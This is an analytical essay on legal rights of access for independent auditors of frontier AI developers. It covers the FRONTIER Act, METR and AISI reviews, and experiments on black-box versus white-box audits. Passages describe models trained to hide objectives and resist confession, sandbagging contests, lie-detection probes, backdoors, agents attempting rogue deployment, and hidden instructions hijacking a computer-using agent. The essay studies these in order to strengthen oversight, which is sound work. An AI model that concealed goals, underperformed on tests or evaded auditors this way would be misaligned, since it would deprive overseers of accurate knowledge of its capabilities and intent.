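Developers would choose and pay both kinds of auditor. The bill forbids a developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. It leaves most such rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who must be satisfied that each firm is independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were and whether there were enough of them.

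In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Lawmakers could keep private auditors and still change who pays them. A fee on developers could fund a common pool, as Ohio's fee on utilities funds its consumer advocate, and the Under Secretary could assign an auditor to each developer, though the FRONTIER Act includes neither measure.

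Under the bill, the Under Secretary would receive the IVO's report directly, and both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted text and supporting materials. The bill is less clear about which version would go to state attorneys general who sign up to receive reports. One clause offers them the reports that IVOs submit, while another has the developer send them the redacted version.

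The rules for the annual audit are more confusing. The bill requires the developer to send a redacted report to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General, and to give them the redacted version if they request access. But a general clause on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, these clauses probably let the Under Secretary see the whole audit and the Attorney General only part of it, even though the Attorney General would bring the enforcement case.

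The developer could redact the public version of an IVO's report only as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, public safety, privacy or its methods of preventing risk. It would have to describe and justify each redaction. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule, if necessary after reading the full text in private. Journalists and researchers could not bring a challenge. They could not use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) either, because the bill exempts IVO reports and supporting materials from it. The exemption does not cover the annual audits, though FOIA's ordinary protection for trade secrets would still apply to them.

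### Other bills and state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would require every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have a licensed IVO verify that it complied with its framework and judge whether the framework was adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would issue the licenses. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the center would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

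The FRONTIER Act provides no comparable budget for the office that would supervise the auditors. It also omits the draft's protection for employees who report violations of federal AI law. This omission significantly weakens an audit scheme that relies partly on interviews, especially after OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with evaluators.

Illinois is the only state in this comparison that has passed a law requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The revenue test excludes companies that spend billions on training but have little revenue yet, though the FRONTIER Act would cover them.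 MINT Research describes a public right to see the summaries but doesn't describe any right for a state body to see the full report. Without that right, Illinois officials would have to largely trust a favorable summary or obtain the report through an investigation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require audits. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. If the state suspected that a company was ignoring its framework, it would have to investigate for itself, whereas in Illinois an auditor would already have checked whether the company was following it.

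The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for only three years, but the override in the later bill has no end date. If the later bill passed, Illinois might never hold its first audit. States would keep their general laws, so Alabama could still have sent its subpoena under consumer protection law.

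Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let evaluators work without a license. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and delays most court review until there is a final order. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Licensing could exclude small research groups with rare skills, but without it the government would lose its simplest way to remove a careless or compliant evaluator.

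OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers at a September meeting that the company supports parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A single federal law would spare OpenAI from complying with several state ones, so its support is weak evidence of how demanding the audits would be.

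The bill has made little visible progress. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

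### The dispute over publication

While Congress considered these bills, developers and evaluators were negotiating what evaluators could publish from independent reviews. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals.

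Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

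The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observation might stop a leak, but it would discourage staff from speaking frankly. So few people can currently do the work that the ban could leave a developer without an auditor, as would happen if there were four qualified firms and five developers. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for narrowly tailored protocols would give an IVO grounds to resist both measures, though a court might have to decide whether the measures were narrow enough.

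Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The first results, published on November 5, suggest that a company's right to redact need not suppress disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

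The FRONTIER Act would control redactions more strictly than this arrangement does, because developers would need a permitted reason for each one and a public official could review it. But it would give developers more control over publication. They would publish the report and write the summary, and the bill gives an IVO no right to publish anything itself. METR, working by invitation, can explain its findings to the public in its own words.

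METR had also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its redacted report found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On November 27, as part of a British parliamentary inquiry, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask about the basis for the redactions. In its reply, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Under the FRONTIER Act, an American official would receive an IVO's full report on the same day as the developer,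 but a foreign legislature would still have to ask the company for it.

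## The case for keeping access voluntary

Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access in 2026, including interviews with its staff and a private version of its risk report, though no law required it to. Opponents of compelled access think a law would discourage arrangements like this. They argue that companies are more candid with evaluators they have invited, that a law would freeze testing methods that change every few months, and that a country acting alone could lose early access to new models.

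### Ministers' and industry's objections

Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, said on the BBC on December 6, 2026 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that a country which legislated might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He sees the race as largely a contest between the United States and China, so British rules could end up applying to nobody. He also said that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

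The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds answered that Britain needs the newest models to defend itself against the dangers she described. British companies mostly get advanced AI through subscriptions and cloud services, so if a model stayed out of the country, its absence could affect many industries at once.

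Constantin, citing the *Guardian*, reports a narrower fear among officials that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute (AISI) to lose its early access to American models. But the government has not ruled out legislation. In September its AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

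The argument about candor is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a company would have disclosed under a different law, but the reasoning is plausible enough. A company must supply what a legal demand covers, but its lawyers have good reason to read the demand narrowly, since anything extra might become evidence against the company.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what voluntary disclosure can add. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR read was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.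 An enforcement agency could have demanded the private version, but Anthropic might have recorded fewer doubts if it had expected an enforcer to read them. Still, the public received the more reassuring version, and learned of the difference only because METR could write about it.

Candid reporting can also coexist with powers to compel access. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly, while its inspectors keep their full powers. An AI law could similarly restrict how enforcers use information that a developer volunteers.

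The technology industry worries more about rigid rules. CCIA, a trade association whose members include AI developers, told a group of British regulators in its *Response to Call for Input* that funding AISI properly might be the best way to base regulation on evidence. It listed voluntary testing with AISI among the steps a responsible developer can take, and asked regulators not to repeat that work. It also warned of an "ossification" of compliance methods when regulators refuse to say whether a new method is acceptable. That warning was not about access laws, but a statute could easily have the same effect.

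METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes assessments of single models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considered periodic assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for finding models that might act against their developers' wishes. A legislature that had written the usual pre-release test into law in 2025 would have locked in a method that METR considered less promising within a year. This is a reason to avoid naming tests in a statute, not to keep access voluntary. A law can grant access and leave the choice of tests to an agency or auditor, as the FRONTIER Act does.

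### What government testers have found

AISI has the longest record of any government tester. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and several other national institutes use its testing software. It is hard to judge from a count how serious the vulnerabilities were, so individual exercises are more informative.

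OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the flaws were harmless. An attacker who combined them with a hidden instruction to the agent could take over the computer it was using about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

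In the other exercise, which began in May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some.

A legal power would probably have made little difference to either result. OpenAI wanted to find these flaws before criminals did, and it could fix them cheaply. Neither exercise tested what a developer would do if an outside finding meant postponing a profitable launch, the case that worries supporters of compulsion. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since also agreed to CAISI reviews before release.

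### METR's assessments in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered the four weeks from February 16 to March 16, 2026. The four participating developers gave METR access to their best internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it hard to shut down. No company could veto the final report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. METR doesn't record any specific change a developer made because of the findings.

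A smaller review had a clearer effect. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. It showed METR five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, had shown that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was incapable of research in key areas. METR recommended a larger and better-worded staff survey, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the review. The review led Anthropic to agree to a better account of its evidence, though not to change a safeguard. An official with the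 power to demand documents and answers could have obtained much the same material, perhaps more slowly.

In the longest assessment, from August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data.

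METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled came mainly from a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed in its letter to the Commons committee. The letter also mentioned voluntary steps toward slower development, but White (2026) did not attribute them to METR's findings, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace before the assessment ended.

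### Where voluntary access fell short

The clearest failures concern models that AISI did not see in time. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to selected American organizations without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model the same week. On September 22 the two companies launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI would not get to test them first, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), relaying an account from *Politico*.

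The White House had asked both companies to wait until American agencies had done their own tests. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who told *Politico* that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's work on Astra suggests that the policy was not yet consistent. The White House dropped the request after 17 days. A British access law would probably not have preserved AISI's access to the models against the White House's wishes. Giving CAISI the power to compel access would not have helped AISI either, unless American law also required CAISI to share the models or its results.

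Short deadlines are easier to fix by law. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, and expected that the models would have scored higher with more work. A right of access alone would still have let OpenAI wait until three weeks before launch to grant it. A minimum testing period would have prevented that, but it would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

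A developer can also withhold information from the public after showing it to an evaluator. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Since METR had already seen this evidence, it would have needed a right to publish it or pass it to an official, rather than a right of access. A right of access might have mattered for other material, because METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

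Some agreements have gone further and let the company approve the whole report. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what had been cut, including details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato said none of the cuts affected the conclusions or tone, and thought the review was reasonable for a report that METR had not intended as formal oversight. A law limiting redactions would therefore have produced a longer report with the same conclusions. Such a law would have been more useful if the company had disliked the conclusions.

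The terms of the spring pilot are more troubling, because any of the companies could have left without explanation before approving the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, seen an alarming draft and left, the published report could have looked the same as it does now. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and objected only to the more important redactions. It attributes choices like these partly to its need for good relations with the companies. A legal power would have made a difference here, because a company with a duty to take part could not have left quietly, and an evaluator that did not need another invitation would have had less reason to be tactful.

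### Would developers leave?

The strength of Reynolds's warning depends on how much a developer would lose by withdrawing. Suppose a developer makes £500 million a year in profit from Britain, and giving inspectors access costs it £20 million a year. Leaving would be irrational even if ten other countries copied the law at the same cost, because the total of £220 million would still be less than the British profit alone. But if the developer also believed there was a one in twenty chance each year of the inspectors leaking a secret worth £10 billion, its expected annual loss would be £500 million, and with the £20 million in access costs it would be better off leaving. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the threat to leave becomes credible mainly when a developer doubts that the inspectors can keep secrets, and that the cost of providing access is unlikely to drive a company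 out on its own.

Delaying a release is much cheaper than leaving the market. Launching a model in Britain three months late would cost this developer at most a quarter of its annual British profit, and probably far less, because customers would keep paying for the older model. A badly designed access law is therefore more likely to delay releases than to drive developers out. A delay would still be a serious problem for a hospital trying to find weaknesses in its systems before attackers with a newer model did.

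In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta did withhold from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, but the dispute was mainly about using Europeans' data for training. No developer appears to have publicly withheld a model because of a duty to give overseers access. This is only modest evidence against Reynolds, because the European Commission's powers to demand access to general-purpose models took effect only in August 2026, and the EU is a much larger market than Britain.

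The American government has shown that it can withdraw access itself. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, and two weeks later it let the company release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Britain had no access law when its testers lost early access in September, so avoiding legislation had not protected them. But ministers recovered the access by persuasion, which might have been harder during a quarrel over a British statute. Even Narayan, who was confident that AISI could test the latest models, said a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence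 of any outcome".

Countries would have a stronger position if they acted together. If Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada required the same access, a developer that refused would lose four markets. If the four also accepted one another's tests, a developer would have to prepare for only one inspection, and fewer people would handle its secrets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like bodies in ten other countries, so some of the necessary staff are already in place. Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that includes independent verification. Business Quarter reports that the government may introduce protections before the talks finish.

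An agreement of this kind would largely counter the threat of commercial withdrawal. But the US government could still hold a model back unless the United States joined or at least agreed not to interfere. The agreement would also give member countries little leverage over a developer that publishes its model's weights and earns nothing there, since users could download the model even if no one had inspected it.

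## How much access an overseer needs

A right of access is only useful if it covers what the overseer needs to see. The EU's AI Act guarantees access through an API and is ambiguous about anything deeper, while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the US Department of Energy a model's weights. If an API is enough for most oversight, the American bill puts developers' most valuable secrets at risk for little benefit. If it isn't, European officials could fully enforce their right to API access and still miss what they were looking for. Researchers have begun to measure how much access oversight requires, which people used to argue about mostly from general principles.

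### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. At the time, outside auditors of the leading models could usually do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues pointed out that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. If a model fails on one request in 10,000, an auditor who sends 3,000 random requests has a 74 percent chance of seeing no failure.

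White-box access lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that cause a failure, using gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. An auditor who can fine-tune the model (train it further) can find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove.

Casper and colleagues also argued for "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor who could see every weight and activation still could not judge how the developer had chosen its training data, so a law has to provide access to both the model and these materials.

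In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. It works the same way on any model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves. They did not settle which audits need more access. Cen later studied that question with Goyal and Ho in the most systematic experiments so far.

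### Three experimental audits

Goyal and colleagues varied an auditor's access to the model, data and computing power. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that outputs a verdict based on whatever the auditor can see, and tested it on new cases. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor, and computing power by the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in the probe. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices to limit the effect of any single run on the average.

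The first audit measured discrimination. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which give a yes-or-no answer based on five numbers. One of the five shows which of two groups a person belongs to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

If a lender's model approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap is 0.15. For all but the smallest probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs.

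An auditor of a lender or hospital may have to work from the organization's records instead of querying its model. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated such audits for two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They gave the auditor summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Measuring a gap between groups is one of the simplest audits, but cutting down or anonymizing the individual records to protect privacy could greatly increase the error. A company could therefore comply with a vague duty to share data and still leave the auditor unable to measure discrimination.

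The second audit looked for cheating by the developer. When the auditor sends a query, a dishonest developer could return the model's response to a different input, perhaps to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and made the false responses hard to detect by choosing substitute inputs that were similar to the real ones and produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

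With only the yes-or-no answer, the probes scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. The model's raw score, which shows its confidence, added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference. When the researchers didn't match the confidence, cheating was far easier to catch, and the raw score alone exposed nearly all of it.

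The third audit tried to detect lies by four language models that anyone can download: Mistral Small, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered true-or-false questions, sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The average AUROC across the four models with the largest probe was as follows:

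| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and output probabilities | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

The first hidden layer makes by far the largest difference, and deeper ones add little. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved the average score by at most 0.035. Size mattered more when data was scarce. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, probe size changed the score by 0.067 to 0.097, depending on the model.

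### When one resource can replace another

Two resources can replace each other if different mixtures of them produce equally good audits. Goyal and colleagues show this with level curves, which join the combinations that achieve the same score. An auditor who sees both the text and the output probabilities scores roughly 0.87 with 1,000 transcripts, and one who sees only the text almost reaches that score with 3,000. On this part of the curve, access to the probabilities replaces about 2,000 transcripts, so a developer that wanted to keep the probabilities secret could offer more transcripts instead.

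Extra transcripts do not make up for a lack of access to hidden layers at a score of 0.92. An auditor with access to one hidden layer reaches that score with 100 transcripts, while an auditor with access to none falls short even with 3,000. The dataset may be partly responsible, because it had only about 450 statements per model, and the later transcripts mostly repeated statements the probe had already seen. A more varied set of 3,000 might have narrowed the difference.

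The number of extra transcripts needed to make up for a lack of hidden-layer access also depends on the model. On Mistral's model, 1,000 transcripts with output probabilities scored 0.856, slightly better than the 0.849 for 100 transcripts with a hidden layer. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.884, far below the 0.983 for 100 transcripts with one. A regulator that tested only Mistral's model might conclude that auditors don't need hidden layers, and a rule based on that conclusion would seriously weaken audits of Qwen.

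With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. In one of the new tests, a user declared a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous science. The model lied by picking a different letter from the one it chose in neutral conditions. Probes with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral's model, which is no better than guessing and slightly worse than the 0.57 and 0.56 they scored with only the text and output probabilities.

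Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognize a model that had been told to lie. More training data of the same kind also tended to make probes with hidden-layer access worse at spotting new kinds of lie. An overseer mostly wants to catch lies nobody has seen before, so I would give the 0.67 more weight than the 0.99 when deciding what a law should require.

### How far the experiments apply

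The layer sizes of the classifiers in the first two audits imply 865 parameters each, so the largest probe, with 200,000, was more than 200 times bigger than the model it was examining. An auditor of a frontier model would instead use a probe smaller than the model. The results on discrimination probably still apply, because they follow from the definition of a fairness gap. The results on cheating are less certain. Goyal and colleagues also assumed that the developer would hand over the genuine activations for the substitute input, but a determined cheat might falsify those too.

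Training a probe requires many examples for which the right answer is known. The researchers had them because they built the classifiers themselves and used a labelled set of lies. An auditor who suspects a developer of cheating has no such examples of that developer's past cheating. But the probes may understate what auditors can do. A different method might get better results from the same resources, and a human investigator, unlike the probes, can choose each query based on the last answer.

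The finding that computing power matters little for detecting lies is also limited to the size of the probe. The Hugging Face investigators needed computing power mainly to read transcripts, which a larger probe would not have done for them. The experiments did not test the value of weights, training data, documents or interviews with staff either.

### Searching for hidden behavior

Goyal's probes all tested for something known in advance. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues studied the harder problem of finding something unknown. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the automated scoring systems used in training would reward, including what they rewarded by mistake. Teams that knew nothing about this then investigated the model. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, access to the weights and training data was enough to uncover the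 objective, while the team limited to an API failed.

The game is weaker evidence for tools that examine a model's internal workings than it seems. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) present it as a success for these tools in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, but the unsuccessful team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the result cannot show which of the two it needed. If the data made the difference, a law could give overseers most of the benefit without exposing the weights. The game also involved only one model and one unsuccessful team, so skill or luck may have affected the result.

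A larger experiment was less favorable to white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version repeatedly and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the hidden behavior in 35.5 percent of attempts.

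The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 percent. A second model wrote varied opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for versions that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. One white-box tool, meant to push the model toward honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use, so a more skilled investigator might have gained more from them.

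Although black-box tools succeeded, a customer's account may not be enough. Many commercial services do not let users abandon the chat format or write the beginning of the model's reply, which was another of the more successful methods. If a statute granted only "access through an API", a developer could offer the ordinary customer version without the most useful functions. Even with those functions, the best tools added little for versions of the model that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession.

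The main worry in testing for dangerous capabilities is that a model might score below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held at Britain's AI Security Institute with outside partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified one of the five correctly using transcripts, prompts and activations, and two when it could also train the models.

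Training was more useful than that result suggests. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved the models that were not underperforming, so it was an unreliable way to tell the two groups apart. But someone testing for dangerous capabilities mainly needs to know what a model can do, and can find that out without determining whether it was underperforming on purpose. This is a strong reason to include fine-tuning in a right of access. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models, which had been deliberately trained to underperform, may be easier to restore than a model that came to underperform without such training.

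### Proposed levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access that a regulator could write into a rule. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, versions without safety training, filters switched off on request | Outline of training topics, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), details of safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
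| AL2 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | At least 20 working days | Large improvements in ability |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, more flexible fine-tuning | Full internal test reports, breakdown of training data | More than 20 working days | Models whose release depends on the result |

The lowest level is formally black-box but provides much more than a customer gets. Developers have not always offered even this level of access. In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, about a quarter of the 20-day minimum. That minimum comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and the three levels are an attempt to do so.

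Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did no experiments of their own. They report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model, so the evidence for AL3 comes from models whose weights are public. They also write that one aspect of access does not appear to substitute for another. Their main example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, which queries would probably miss even if the auditor had all the documents. This finding and Goyal's can both be right despite the apparent conflict, because Goyal's exchange of transcripts for output probabilities concerned behavior that was visible in the replies. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that output probabilities could partly make up for a short evaluation, because the auditor would need fewer samples.

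Seth and Sankarapu make a more fundamental objection to relying on queries. If a model conceals a hidden objective whenever someone tests it, its test record will be identical to that of a model with no such objective. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is concealing one perfectly. After 10,000 clean tests, the estimate should still be 5 percent, because the results would be the same either way. Real models may conceal less perfectly, so tests are still worth running. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of behavior are enough to measure bias or show that a model has some ability, but they object to using them as proof that a model has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive.

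They propose that independent verifiers reproduce evidence from inside the model. The verifiers would have to show that a probe detects the relevant property, that disabling certain components changes the behavior as predicted, and, through a comparison, that the mechanism appeared during safety training. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95 on examples of concealment it had not been trained on. In Goyal's experiments, probes that averaged 0.99 on familiar lies did no better than chance on some unfamiliar ones, which suggests that a developer could pass easily if it chose the test examples.

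Seth and Sankarapu recognize that the methods are immature and want a voluntary trial before any mandate. If the trial fails, they want governments to narrow the claims that developers must prove. I think regulators should narrow them now, because no level of access can currently establish that a model has no hidden objective. A legal duty to prove it would mostly lead developers to file confident assurances they can't support.

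### Matching access to the task

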